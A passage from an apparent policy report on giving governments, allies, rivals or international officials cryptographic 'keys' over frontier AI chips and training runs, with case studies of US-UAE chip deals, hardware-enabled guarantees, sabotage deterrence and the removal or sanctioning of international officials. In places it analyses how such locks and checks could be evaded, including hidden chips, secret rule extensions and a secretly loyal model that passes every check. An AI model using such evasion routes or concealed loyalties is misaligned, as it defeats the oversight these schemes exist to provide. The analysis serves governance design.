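In May 2025, Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled plans for a group of data centres in Abu Dhabi that would eventually have 5 gigawatts of capacity. The US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says that G42, an Emirati AI company, would build the site and American companies would operate the data centres. Only large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers could use the computing power.

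Sources told Reuters that the Emirates might import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, according to Arab Times. The Commerce Department's first approval for G42 itself, in November 2025, allowed it to buy the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on strict security and reporting conditions (US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). The first advanced chips had arrived by May 2026.

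Washington relaxed its terms in July 2026. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists the buyers that no longer need a licence for each purchase:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces
- eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google, and their subsidiaries
- G42 and its cloud company Core42, until 6 April 2027

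To keep their status after that date, G42 and Core42 must either "become U.S. companies" or apply for renewed approval. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export-control experts had never seen such a condition and did not know how a company could meet it. Meeting it might mean registering in an American state or selling a majority stake to Americans. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that Emirati officials have indicated G42 plans to become mostly American-owned.

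If it does, G42 will find it harder to sell "sovereign AI", its promise that governments can use its computers without coming under American law. It would also be less useful as an independent keyholder, because a president could put pressure on an American G42 in many of the ways he can already put pressure on OpenAI. A designer who had counted G42's key as foreign would have to reconsider whether it still was.

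### What each side can withhold

The Commerce Secretary decides on applications for licence-free status within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. All three work for the president, so in practice this is a 1-of-1 rule. The department issued the July rule without public comment and put it into effect four days before publishing it. Saudi Arabia is in a weaker position than the Emirates. Its AI company Humain won approval for the same number of chips as G42 in 2025, but EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026) notes that Humain still depends on a licence that Washington can revoke for a particular product or user.

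Washington's strongest threat is to stop new shipments. The July rule governs who may receive chips, so letting G42's approval expire would not switch off chips already installed. American companies that operate the sites could withdraw, but the Emirates might be able to find other staff. A chip-level lock with expiring licences would give Washington a much stronger veto, because Washington could also stop the installed chips.

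Washington may soon get a closer view of how G42 uses its chips. *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, from the UAE Embassy, describes a system G42 is testing that uses cryptography to track the work done on its clusters and shows American partners in real time who is using them. The embassy has an interest in making the system sound reassuring, and it is still a pilot. If it works, it could help keyholders check that a run matches the request they approved. It could also let one government monitor another's computing without offering comparable access in return.

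The Emirates have some power over Washington too. They could cut off the electricity or seize the buildings, although they would then struggle to replace the chips. They have promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States and have invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. G42's own investors include Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, which have influence in Washington and would lose from a ban. The Emirates also host American military bases, which gives them more leverage.

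The UAE has already used its value as an ally to get better terms. Emirati forces carried out dozens of airstrikes in the American war against Iran, and the Commerce Department cited the country's support when it relaxed the chip export rules. A state that receives chips as a reward for joining a war may be reluctant to refuse the same president's next request.

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati national security adviser and brother of the UAE's president, controls G42. In January 2025 he and others agreed to invest $500 million for a 49% stake in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company started by the Trump family. The White House denies any conflict of interest, and the timing alone doesn't prove that the investment bought access to chips. But an audit of independence would have to record the investment, because an ally's key gives less protection if the people who control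 it are in business with the US president's family. Before they won Congress in the November elections, Democrats said they would investigate if they won.

The war also showed that a keyholder can lose its equipment. Attacks in March 2026 hit two of Amazon's data centres in the Emirates, and in September the company said it could not restore data stored only in one of the affected zones. An allied state that kept its only signing key in such a data centre could lose the key in an attack and accidentally freeze a scheme.

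### American rules inside other countries

The US government extended its export controls again on 16 November 2026. The new rule requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. The limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting the work between sites.

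The same rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Singapore evidently got no exemption for belonging to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on chips, AI and critical minerals. American-based companies operating in the five countries are exempt if they report monthly, so the rule treats an American company in Singapore better than a Singaporean one.

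### How allies could get a real vote

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, outlines a more orderly system in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Governments would first give each chip an identity number and record it in a registry. They would then track who had the chips, carry out random audits and eventually add controls to the hardware.

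This would give allies a standard to aim for, instead of a president's changing judgement. But the agreement's penalty is losing access to imported chips, which is a weak threat against the United States, whose companies design them, so the agreement would do least to restrain the country where a power grab using frontier AI is perhaps most likely.

Belfield also proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together. It would begin with a pilot, grow if that went well, later absorb the remaining frontier projects, and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield thinks this partnership could be safer, more legitimate and less prone to misuse than projects run by technology companies or a single state.

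Allies could spot abuses more easily from inside the project than from outside. But Davidson and colleagues' warning about a single national project applies here too, because the partnership would absorb the outside projects that could check its models. The voting rule would also matter a great deal, because if the United States could outvote everyone else, its allies could watch the project they were paying for but couldn't stop it.

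Intelsat, the satellite organisation that *How to make the future better* suggests as a model, avoided this problem. When it began in 1964, the American member had 61% of the votes. Major decisions needed the largest member's share plus at least 12.5 percentage points, or 73.5% at the start. The United States could therefore block these decisions but could not pass them without some of its partners. An AI partnership could use the same rule for large training runs and, more importantly, for changes to the voting rule itself.

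Some middle powers could use what they supply to bargain for a vote. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could together demand keys to future American clusters in return for continued supply. Cutting off supply would take years to have much effect, because American data centres would still have their existing chips. Washington could also retaliate, since ASML's machines contain American parts and all three countries rely on American military protection.

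A smaller state might settle for protecting its own computing. Since 2019, Estonia has kept copies of important government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, which Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian permission. EnterpriseAM reports that the Emirates have been prominent in discussions about building similar "digital embassies". These could protect a state's data only if the host government respects the agreement, since its police could still enter by force. They would also give the state no say over anyone else's training runs.

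### When an ally would refuse

An ally's key is most useful against a president who has taken control of the institutions at home, because he can't dismiss the British prime minister or appoint Japan's judges.

But he could threaten to withdraw troops, stop sharing intelligence or cut off chips. Such a threat would work best on the allies that depend most on American protection, and it could make several of them give in at once. France, which has its own nuclear weapons, would probably find it easier to refuse than a country that relies on American forces to deter an invasion.

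Adding allies to the scheme helps only if the signing rule requires more than one of them to sign. Suppose that three allied states hold keys, that at least one must sign, and that a president has a 10% chance of winning over each of them separately. He then has a 27% chance of getting a signature, compared with 10% if there were only one ally, because he can approach all three and needs only one. Requiring two of the three to sign cuts his chance to 2.8%, unless a single threat wins over all of them, but it also lets any two allies block every run.

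Allies may also willingly approve a use they could veto. Britain agreed to the bombing of Japan because it was fighting the same war, and the United Arab Emirates might well approve a military AI project aimed at Iran. An allied veto therefore gives a shared enemy less protection than it gives other allies.

American voters might reasonably ask why a foreign government should be able to stop an American company. They cannot remove that government, and it might refuse a harmless run to win a trade dispute or protect its own AI industry. The senators who discovered the Quebec Agreement had a similar complaint, and the agreement's secrecy made it worse. Congress would be more likely to accept an allied veto if it had voted for one openly and the veto covered only the largest runs.

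The choice of ally matters for the same reason. A British government that helped an American president seize power would have to answer to Parliament and voters. The Emirates' rulers don't face competitive national elections, so they could sign off with much less risk of losing office. Even a democratic ally can change its position after an election, which is one more reason to let approvals expire.

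## Rival great powers as joint signers of chip rules

An ally might approve a dangerous AI run because it needs American protection. China doesn't need that protection, and it would have more to fear than most allies from an American project to dominate the world. A rival is therefore a good choice of keyholder to prevent one nation's dominance, if the two sides can agree on a chip lock at all.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how rival powers might share control over the rules for AI chips. The chips would enforce the rules automatically. For example, they might refuse to train a model above a certain size unless it passed safety checks. A training run that follows the rules would not need a signature. The states with keys, called approvers, would sign only changes to the rules.

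### How approvers would change the rules

The basic scheme works like this:

1. During assembly, the manufacturer puts the approvers' public keys into a security processor attached to each AI chip. The approvers would probably be major states or groups of states.
2. To change the rules, all the approvers sign an update. The processor rejects any update that lacks a signature.
3. Each update expires after a time stated in the update itself, perhaps three months. The earliest versions might last only a month, so that approvers could fix bugs quickly.
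4. If the approvers can't agree on a new update, a smaller number of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one.
5. If too few sign the extension, the chip locks or falls back on a simpler and stricter set of rules.

Without an expiry date, a data-centre owner could avoid stricter rules by never installing them.

The fallback would always allow small computations. A chip could run anything if it belonged to a small enough cluster with a slow enough connection to the outside world. Aarne and Petrie would set the limit near the computing power that criminals could get anyway, for instance from consumer chips. The fallback could also permanently allow particular tasks, such as running a model that approvers have confirmed is safe. A breakdown in negotiations would then stop frontier development but leave many existing services running.

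The fallback is reassuring because it is permanent, but its permanence is also a risk. In their technical report on the same chips, Petrie and Aarne point out that if someone found a security flaw in the fallback, nobody could fix it without the users' cooperation. They also think a fallback would be too difficult for early versions of the hardware, which would have to lock completely.

### Why each great power would want a veto

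The main alternative to unanimous approval is an m-of-n vote. States could have different numbers of votes, and even a large multinational company might bargain for a vote.

A major state would worry that the others could write rules against it. They might slow down a type of chip that it uses more than anyone else, because of a political quarrel or to make it share its technology. If an update needs m of n votes, a state needs n − m + 1 votes to block it alone. (Aarne and Petrie's figure is one too few.) If an update needs 10 of 15 votes, a state with five votes can still lose, because the other ten are enough. If it needs 11, five votes are a veto, but three states could each have a veto only by holding all 15 votes. If it needs 12, four votes are a veto, so three states could each have a veto and leave three votes for everyone else.

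Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on near-unanimity among themselves. One advantage they see in a supermajority vote is that it could restrain a single state that was becoming too powerful. States might agree to this early on, when none of them knows which state that will be.

Smaller states could share one approver's seat. This would give them a reason to join, but they would need their own signing rule, and a great power could try to capture enough of them to control the seat.

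Unanimity also lets the least cautious approver decide how strict the rules are. Suppose three approvers would ban a new training method if its chance of causing a catastrophe were above 1%, 5% and 20% respectively. If they all put the chance at 10%, two want the ban and the third blocks it. Each extra approver makes it more likely that somebody will tolerate a high risk.

The reverse is true if the chips start with strict rules. Aarne and Petrie imagine that after a serious accident, governments might introduce chips that block nearly all large computations, then add exceptions over time. Under unanimity, every exception would need the most cautious approver's consent.

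### Ransom and secret escapes

Approvers could also use their power to extend the current rules as leverage over one another. Suppose there are three approving blocs and any two can grant an extension. If two refuse, the third can't keep the chips running, so the two can demand money or technology from it. Their refusal would stop their own chips as well, so the threat is most convincing from blocs that depend less on frontier AI or have found a way around the lock.

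Letting any one bloc extend the rules would remove this threat but make cheating easier. After all three blocs approved a stricter update, one could secretly sign an extension of the old rules for some of its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer update exists.

| Signatures needed for an extension | Refusals that let the rules expire | Blocs needed to keep old rules going in secret |
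|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 3 |

If smaller states hold the third seat, a great power that gains control of it has the two signatures the 2-of-3 rule requires and can do either of these things alone.

Chips could report which version of the rules they are using, but a government might hide some chips in a secret data centre and claim they were lost in transit. Another option is to keep each approver's private key inside a secure device that numbers every signature and will not sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research.

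In the worst case Aarne and Petrie describe, a state finds a flaw that frees a very large number of its chips from the rules. If the other states discover this, they will want to free their own chips too, but that requires an update signed by every approver, and the state that escaped refuses to sign. The others can keep their chips working by extending the old rules, but the chips remain restricted. Their only other options would be to break the locks on their own chips, spend years replacing them or attack the first state's data centres. Aarne and Petrie warn that even the possibility of being left so far behind might make the scheme unacceptable to important states.

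A designer could reduce this danger by letting any two of the three blocs lift the rules for everyone. Petrie and Aarne say that different kinds of update could require different numbers of signatures, so the hardware could allow this. But any two blocs could then end the agreement whenever they chose.

### When it pays to break the agreement

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to estimate whether two rival states would keep an agreement. If both cooperate, each gets a payoff of 1. If either breaks the agreement, the other does too, and they race. The model has three quantities:

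- V is the value of winning the race, compared with 1 for cooperating.
- c is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both, such as a war or loss of control over AI.
- p is the chance that the state that broke the agreement first would win, if there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. The first state to defect can therefore expect V × (1 − c) × p, and the other can expect V × (1 − c) × (1 − p). Neither gains by defecting first if

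V × (1 − c) × p < 1

Suppose that winning is worth 1.5, cooperating is worth 1, and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. Defecting is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 × p, or 1.35p, where p is a state's chance of winning if it defects. The agreement is stable if p is below 1 ÷ 1.35, or about 74%, which is nearly three-to-one odds. At 75%, the figure in the report's main text, defecting is worth 1.0125, slightly more than cooperating.

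The main text also says that the agreement is stable if states value winning at *least* 1.5 times as much as cooperating. This should be at *most* 1.5 times, as in the appendix's calculation, because a bigger prize makes defection more tempting.

| Value of winning | Chance of catastrophe | Agreement is stable if a first defector's chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
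| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

The appendix is also wrong that cooperation is stable, however likely the defector is to win, if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 ÷ V. The right threshold is 1 − 1 ÷ V. If V, the value of winning, is 3, the appendix's threshold is 33%, but a state certain of winning would still gain by defecting until the risk of catastrophe reached 67%.

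The results depend heavily on V, whose value nobody knows. Aarne and Petrie estimate it would be between 2 and 10 if states valued territory and resources in proportion to their size, and near 1 if they mostly wanted to keep what they have. They choose 1.5 as a compromise. For the 10% risk, they cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie assume an uncontrolled race would be more dangerous than that.

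The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction, which makes racing look worse than it probably is. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74% threshold would fall to about 68%.

A state that is already ahead is harder to persuade to join. With an 80% chance of winning, a V of 1.5 and a 10% risk of catastrophe, it can expect 1.08 from racing and only 1 from the agreement. The state that is behind might have to offer something extra, such as trade concessions.

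V may also be higher for a ruler than for the country. A president who thought winning the race would keep him in power for life might value winning at 3 or more. He would then defect even without a head start, because his 50% chance of winning would be above the 37% in the last row of the table.

### Checking without a lock

Keeping p low can make an agreement more stable. Aarne and Petrie conclude that chips that only report what they have done may achieve this better than chips that enforce rules. States would use the security processors to prove that they were following agreed limits, but the hardware would not stop them from breaking those limits.

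If one state cheated and its rival found out, the rival could respond immediately with its own unrestricted chips. The cheater's chance of winning would stay close to 50%, so cheating would be worth about 0.68 in the first example. With enforced rules, a state that had secretly evaded the restrictions would face rivals whose chips were still restricted. If that raised its chance of winning to 90%, cheating would be worth about 1.22.

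However, an agreement without a lock could collapse suddenly, because both sides would have large numbers of chips ready for the kinds of training they had been avoiding. Verification would also fail if a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours, before anyone responded. Aarne and Petrie did not find such a rapid advantage particularly plausible in 2025.

Rivals may be most likely to keep an arrangement in which they hold no keys. They would learn about a dangerous run and could threaten to retaliate, but a leader willing to accept the consequences could continue it.

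### Chips that neither side trusts

Both kinds of agreement need chips that all sides trust, and China already suspects American ones. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to meet American limits on exports to China. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features in exported chips. It gave no public evidence that the H20 contained hidden controls, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Whether or not Chinese officials believed the accusation, they would be unlikely to accept American-made controls without verifying them.

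This kind of suspicion has some grounds. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that rivals design the lock together and explain every choice, which would make it harder to justify one that hides a weakness.

If the two sides can't work together, each could make its own security processor, and every device would contain both. The device would lock if the processors gave different answers. A backdoor in one would be useless without a matching backdoor in the other. Each side could also build a protective case, one inside the other. Aarne and Petrie think that doubling the security hardware might be affordable if it raised the extra cost from, say, 5% to 10%.

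The factories would also need inspectors. Aarne and Petrie propose an international body that would keep staff from each major bloc on site and run detailed tests on one finished device in every thousand. If someone slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the tests would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1,000) of including at least one. With 100 compromised devices, the chance would be about 10%. Sampling would therefore be much better at catching someone equipping a secret data centre than someone who needed only a few chips to steal a model.

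Diplomacy between the United States and China has not reached joint signing of chip rules. Axios reported in September 2026 that after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, with another exchange due by November. Beijing calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Such a channel could help the two governments avoid misreading an accident as an attack. Giving each other a say over their chips would be a far bigger step, and would probably need years of hardware work and much more trust.

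### Sabotage as an unofficial veto

Rival powers can try to stop each other's AI projects without jointly signing chip rules. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). States would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed likely to produce superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. They might start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres.

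Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that states could already do this. Frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, most AI companies have poor security, and powerful states could interrupt the supply of chips for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja would reserve the strongest threats for particularly dangerous steps, especially letting AI systems design their successors without human involvement.

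MAIM in effect gives a veto to every state that can carry out the threat. It needs no treaty, no special chips and no agreement on who the keyholders are. Aarne and Petrie describe a less explosive version of the same idea, in which each bloc could refuse the licences that keep the others' chips running. Unlike a missile strike, an expired licence leaves the data centre intact, and a state can issue a new one if it was wrong.

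Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined state. Hendrycks and Khoja discuss an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, who argue that a state that gives up a project ends up about as badly off as one that loses it to an attack, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that defending the project would use up money and effort, and that smaller attacks would show how far rivals were willing to go. Their reply makes a reasonable case that sabotage would slow the project down, but a less convincing one that the threat would keep it from starting.

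Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that AI could improve itself so quickly, over days or weeks, that rivals would have no time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give rivals months or years. If those projections are wrong, states would have to attack much earlier, when they would be less sure what the other side was doing.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is also imperfect. Nuclear deterrence works partly because a country can strike back after an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence in which the winner dominates so completely that the loser cannot strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not rely on retaliation, because states would disrupt a project before it succeeded. That answers the objection, but the strategy then depends on good intelligence about rivals' projects,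 because a government that misjudged a rival's progress might start a war over an ordinary training run.

Better security could make the threats more violent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. But AI companies also need strong security against thieves and their own disloyal employees, and a data centre that a foreign state can easily sabotage may also be easy for others to break into.

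Hendrycks and Khoja hope states will move from spying and threats to inspections and agreed limits. If they are right, MAIM might lead rivals to accept the kind of verification Aarne and Petrie describe.

### Rivals and each other's citizens

A rival's veto protects states from each other but may not protect citizens from their own rulers. A president who used AI to rig elections and arrest his opponents would not necessarily make the United States more dangerous to China. The Chinese government might even prefer a weakened and divided America. It would also have a reason not to set a precedent for foreign interference in how governments treat their own people.

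The rulers of two rival powers could agree to sign chip rules that exempt domestic policing and surveillance, each accepting the other's exemption in return for their own. They could do this without forging a signature or capturing another signer.

Aarne and Petrie try to prevent governments from abusing the scheme by limiting it to genuine threats to international security. That limit makes sense as a guard against foreign governments using the lock to meddle, but it also gives the other approvers a good reason to ignore a coup. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments accept legal and perhaps constitutional limits on how they use the chips' controls. Such limits help while courts can enforce them, which is much less likely after a successful power grab.

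Some protections against rivals would make a coup easier. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could accept a licence signed by any one of several major states (a 1-of-5 rule, if there were five). No state could then shut down another's chips by refusing to sign. But the head of any of those states could also license a run that helped him seize power at home, because he would need no other state's signature.

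Under automatic rules, a national leader could not train a model above the agreed size, however firmly he controlled his own country, unless the other approvers agreed or he found a way around the lock. He might not need a larger model, since one small enough to satisfy the other states could still be good enough to run a police force or help plan a coup. A secretly loyal model could also pass every check on its size and on the computing power used to train it.

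If he succeeded, he would inherit his country's key. The other approvers might refuse to recognise his government, but removing his key from the chips would take an update signed by every approver, including him.

Dividing each state's key among several domestic institutions would help. The American signature, for example, might require the president, Congress and a court to sign together, so that a president could not use it alone. Aarne and Petrie consider splitting a state's votes among independent representatives, but expect that states would make them vote together. Rival states have no obvious reason to object to this, and a government that shares little power at home is unlikely to divide control of its key.

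## International officials as custodians, and how member states have removed them

Governments that don't trust each other's signatures might agree to give a key to an international official meant to serve them all. How much this protects anyone depends on what a powerful state can do to the official. In 2002 the United States led other governments in dismissing the head of a disarmament agency. Since 2025 it has imposed sanctions on judges and prosecutors at the International Criminal Court.

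### An organisation's members and its staff

An "international body" could hold a key through a council of member states or through its own staff. In a council, governments vote on whether to sign, and each follows its own interests. If the staff hold the key, a director-general or a team of officials decides, and the organisation's treaty usually forbids them to take orders from any government. The model for this rule is Article 100 of the United Nations Charter, which bars the Secretary-General and the staff from seeking or receiving instructions from governments and commits member states not to try to influence them.

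A plotter would need many votes to control the council's key but might need only one person to control the staff's. The two keys are also not fully separate, because member states choose the director-general, who heads the staff, and pay the staff's salaries. If the same majority can direct the council and replace the director-general, the two keys should be counted as one.

### The dismissal of José Bustani

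José Bustani, a Brazilian, became Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in 1997. The OPCW's treaty has its own version of Article 100, which covers the Director-General and the inspectors. In May 2000 the member states reappointed him by acclamation for a second four-year term, due to end in May 2005.

The best record of what followed is *Judgment No. 2232* of the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies. On 28 February 2002 the American representative criticised Bustani's management and asked him to resign. The United States accused him of poor financial management, a lack of transparency, negligence and destroying staff morale. He stayed, so in March the United States asked the OPCW's Executive Council for a vote of no confidence in him. Seventeen members voted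 for the motion, five voted against and 18 abstained, so it fell well short of the required two-thirds of all council members.

The United States then called a special session of all the member states. On 22 April they dismissed him with immediate effect, by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

Bustani told the tribunal that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. He has also said publicly that its real objection was to his efforts to bring Iraq into the treaty, which would have meant chemical weapons inspections there while Washington was considering war. The OPCW replied that some states had long doubted his management and had renewed his term only because nobody else was available. The only reason member states gave for dismissing him was a "lack of confidence" in him, which does little to settle which account is right.

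The 43 abstentions helped the United States because the rule counted only votes for and against. The 48 states that voted for removal made up 87% of the votes counted, although they were fewer than half of the states taking part. A compute scheme that counts silence as refusal loses the benefit of that rule if states can remove the keyholder while many of them abstain.

### The judgment, 15 months later

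The OPCW argued that the vote was a political decision, which an employment tribunal could not review. The tribunal disagreed, holding that ending an official's appointment early is an administrative decision even if the motives are political. *Casenote*, a legal commentary on the case, points out that the issue is difficult because the head of an international organisation is more than just an employee.

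In July 2003 the tribunal announced its ruling that the dismissal was unlawful. It reasoned that officials would be "vulnerable to pressures and to political change" if member states could end their appointments whenever they liked. Member states could still dismiss an official for grave misconduct, but only after the official had been able to present a defence to an independent and impartial body. Bustani had answered the accusations only before the governments that were about to vote on them.

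The tribunal cancelled the decision and ordered the OPCW to pay his salary up to May 2005, plus €50,000 for moral injury. He had asked for €1 million, which he meant to give to the OPCW's work in developing countries. He didn't ask for his job back, and by his account the OPCW had found a replacement within two months. The United States was not a party to the case, so the OPCW had to pay, and all its members share its costs.

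If Bustani had held a compute key, the judgment would have come too late, because a successor could have approved several frontier training runs before the tribunal ruled. Even a successor who wanted to be independent would have known that they could be removed as Bustani was.

### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The United States could call a vote on removing Bustani because it was a member of the OPCW. It is not a member of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for genocide, war crimes and similar offences, so it has no vote on who works there. It objects to the court's investigation of American forces in Afghanistan, since closed, and to its arrest warrants for Israeli leaders, arguing that neither the United States nor Israel has accepted the court's authority. The court claims authority over crimes committed by anyone on a member's territory, and Palestine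 is a member.

President Trump signed an order authorising sanctions in February 2025. The list below combines the dates in National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* with the names and totals in Associated Press' *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court's president* (2026) and Common Dreams' *ICC Slams New US Sanctions on Judges as 'Flagrant Attack'* (2025):

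- February 2025: the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan
- June 2025: four judges
- August 2025: two more judges and both deputy prosecutors
- December 2025: two more judges
- August 2026: the court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer
- October 2026: the court as an institution

By August 2026 the sanctions covered nine of the court's 18 judges. If all 18 judges were keyholders and starting a run required any ten of them, nine refusals would block it. A government that frightened the nine sanctioned judges into refusing could therefore block a run without having a vote itself.

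The December sanctions came three days after the appeals judges rejected an Israeli attempt to block an investigation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the two judges had voted with the majority. Governments would likewise know how each keyholder had decided if a compute scheme published individual decisions. Some cryptographic schemes combine approvals into one signature that does not reveal who contributed. This would make it harder to punish individual keyholders, but also harder for the public to notice that someone had gained control of them.

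US sanctions affect the daily lives of International Criminal Court judges even outside the United States. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, lost credit cards issued in the Netherlands and Canada, and the French judge Nicolas Guillou can't use any Visa or Mastercard, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* (2026). Foreign banks and other companies often comply because they could otherwise lose access to the American banking system, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026).

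Khan also reported losing his work email, which Microsoft provided. Microsoft denied the allegation and has said it never suspended its services to the court. That statement is about the court as a whole, so it doesn't settle what happened to Khan's account. The court has since moved from Microsoft's office software to openDesk, a German alternative.

### A court with an expiry date

The October sanctions did not shut the court down immediately, because the US Treasury issued licences that allow some dealings with it. The broadest licence expires on 7 April 2027. In Tulsa Today's *International Criminal Court Sanctions* (2026), the State Department explains that this gives member states time to address American concerns, and that Washington can adjust the licence depending on their progress. The United States in effect holds a key to the court, because the licence lapses unless Washington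 renews it.

The International Criminal Court says it will keep working. Three of its judges are suing the American government, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* (2026) reports that the court has paid staff part of their 2026 salaries early and that member states are discussing whether the European Central Bank could handle its money. The European Union could use its "blocking statute" to forbid European companies from complying with the sanctions. The Dutch foreign minister calls this the "nuclear option", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (2026).

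The sanctions have probably affected governments and partner organisations more than the judges. The judges ruled against Israel in the December 2025 case, ten months after the sanctions began, and the trial of former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte opened on 30 November 2026. Outsiders can't tell whether prosecutors have quietly avoided other cases. Associated Press' *Under sanctions from Washington, the International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting* reports that seven countries have announced in the past year that they are leaving the court, and that one of them, Chad, cited the United States. A partner organisation also withdrew from a project to provide medical care for victims, delaying it by more than a year.

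Some governments want to offer concessions, and diplomats have circulated ideas that include ending the court's power to prosecute sitting heads of state. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) argues that meeting the American demands would let the Trump administration decide whom the court can prosecute. Changing the court's treaty requires approval by two-thirds of its members and then ratification, so it could not happen quickly. In a compute scheme, a president who couldn't make an official sign could likewise threaten the whole organisation until its members exempted his government's chips.

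### How governments can reach an official

Member states have the most direct influence when they choose the head of an organisation. A candidate may make promises to win votes, and one who wants a second term has to keep powerful states happy. In 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali, although the other 14 members of the Security Council supported him.

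Large contributors can also apply pressure through money, as in the threat that Bustani described, and through secondment, in which a government lends an official to an organisation for a few years. A seconded official who expects to return to a ministry at home has a reason to please it, whatever the treaty says about instructions. An AI agency would be tempted to rely on secondment because it would need specialists it might not be able to afford.

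An official's nationality offers limited protection. Akane is from Japan, an American ally and the court's largest contributor. Japan criticised the sanctions on her and agreed to pay its 2027 contribution early, which will cover nearly two months of the court's spending, according to UA.News' *ICC President Akane to urge states to support court after US sanctions*. The early payment helps fund the court but doesn't remove her from the sanctions list. A government can put far more pressure on its own citizens than on foreigners.

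An organisation's location can also affect who is able to take part in its decisions. The ICC's member states had planned to hold their 2026 meeting at UN headquarters in New York. Libnanews' *CPI* (2026) reports that they moved it to The Hague because sanctions and visa restrictions might have kept some participants away. A keyholder who had to sign in person in New York could be refused entry to the United States and so be unable to vote.

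### What an international AI body might do

*Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, describes a fairly modest role for an international body. Before training a highly capable model, a developer would notify its host government or the designated international body. The company providing the computing power would check for this notice before letting the developer use the chips. At first, this would apply only to large training runs.

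An international body in this system could receive information about a run but could not refuse it. The developer could instead notify only the host government, which would let a president hide the run from the body. Requiring the developer to notify both would close this gap.

The board says the system could grow to include licensing developers, and the international body would hold a real key if it issued the licences. The board also suggests neutral data centres that rival parties would build and guard together, so they could check sensitive work without revealing secrets. Belfield's certifying agency and Aarne and Petrie's factory inspectors would have narrower jobs.

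The board also considers chips that could prove facts about a run without an inspector, which would help if rivals can't find a third party they all trust. Experts disagree about whether such chips would work between states. The most optimistic expect production at scale within two years, for tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic think it is impossible.

The brief leaves the political problems to others, including who would appoint the body's officials and who could dismiss them. The international body in the seven-holder example would provide much less protection against a head of state who could replace its director as easily as the United States replaced Bustani.

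### Four ways to protect the keyholder

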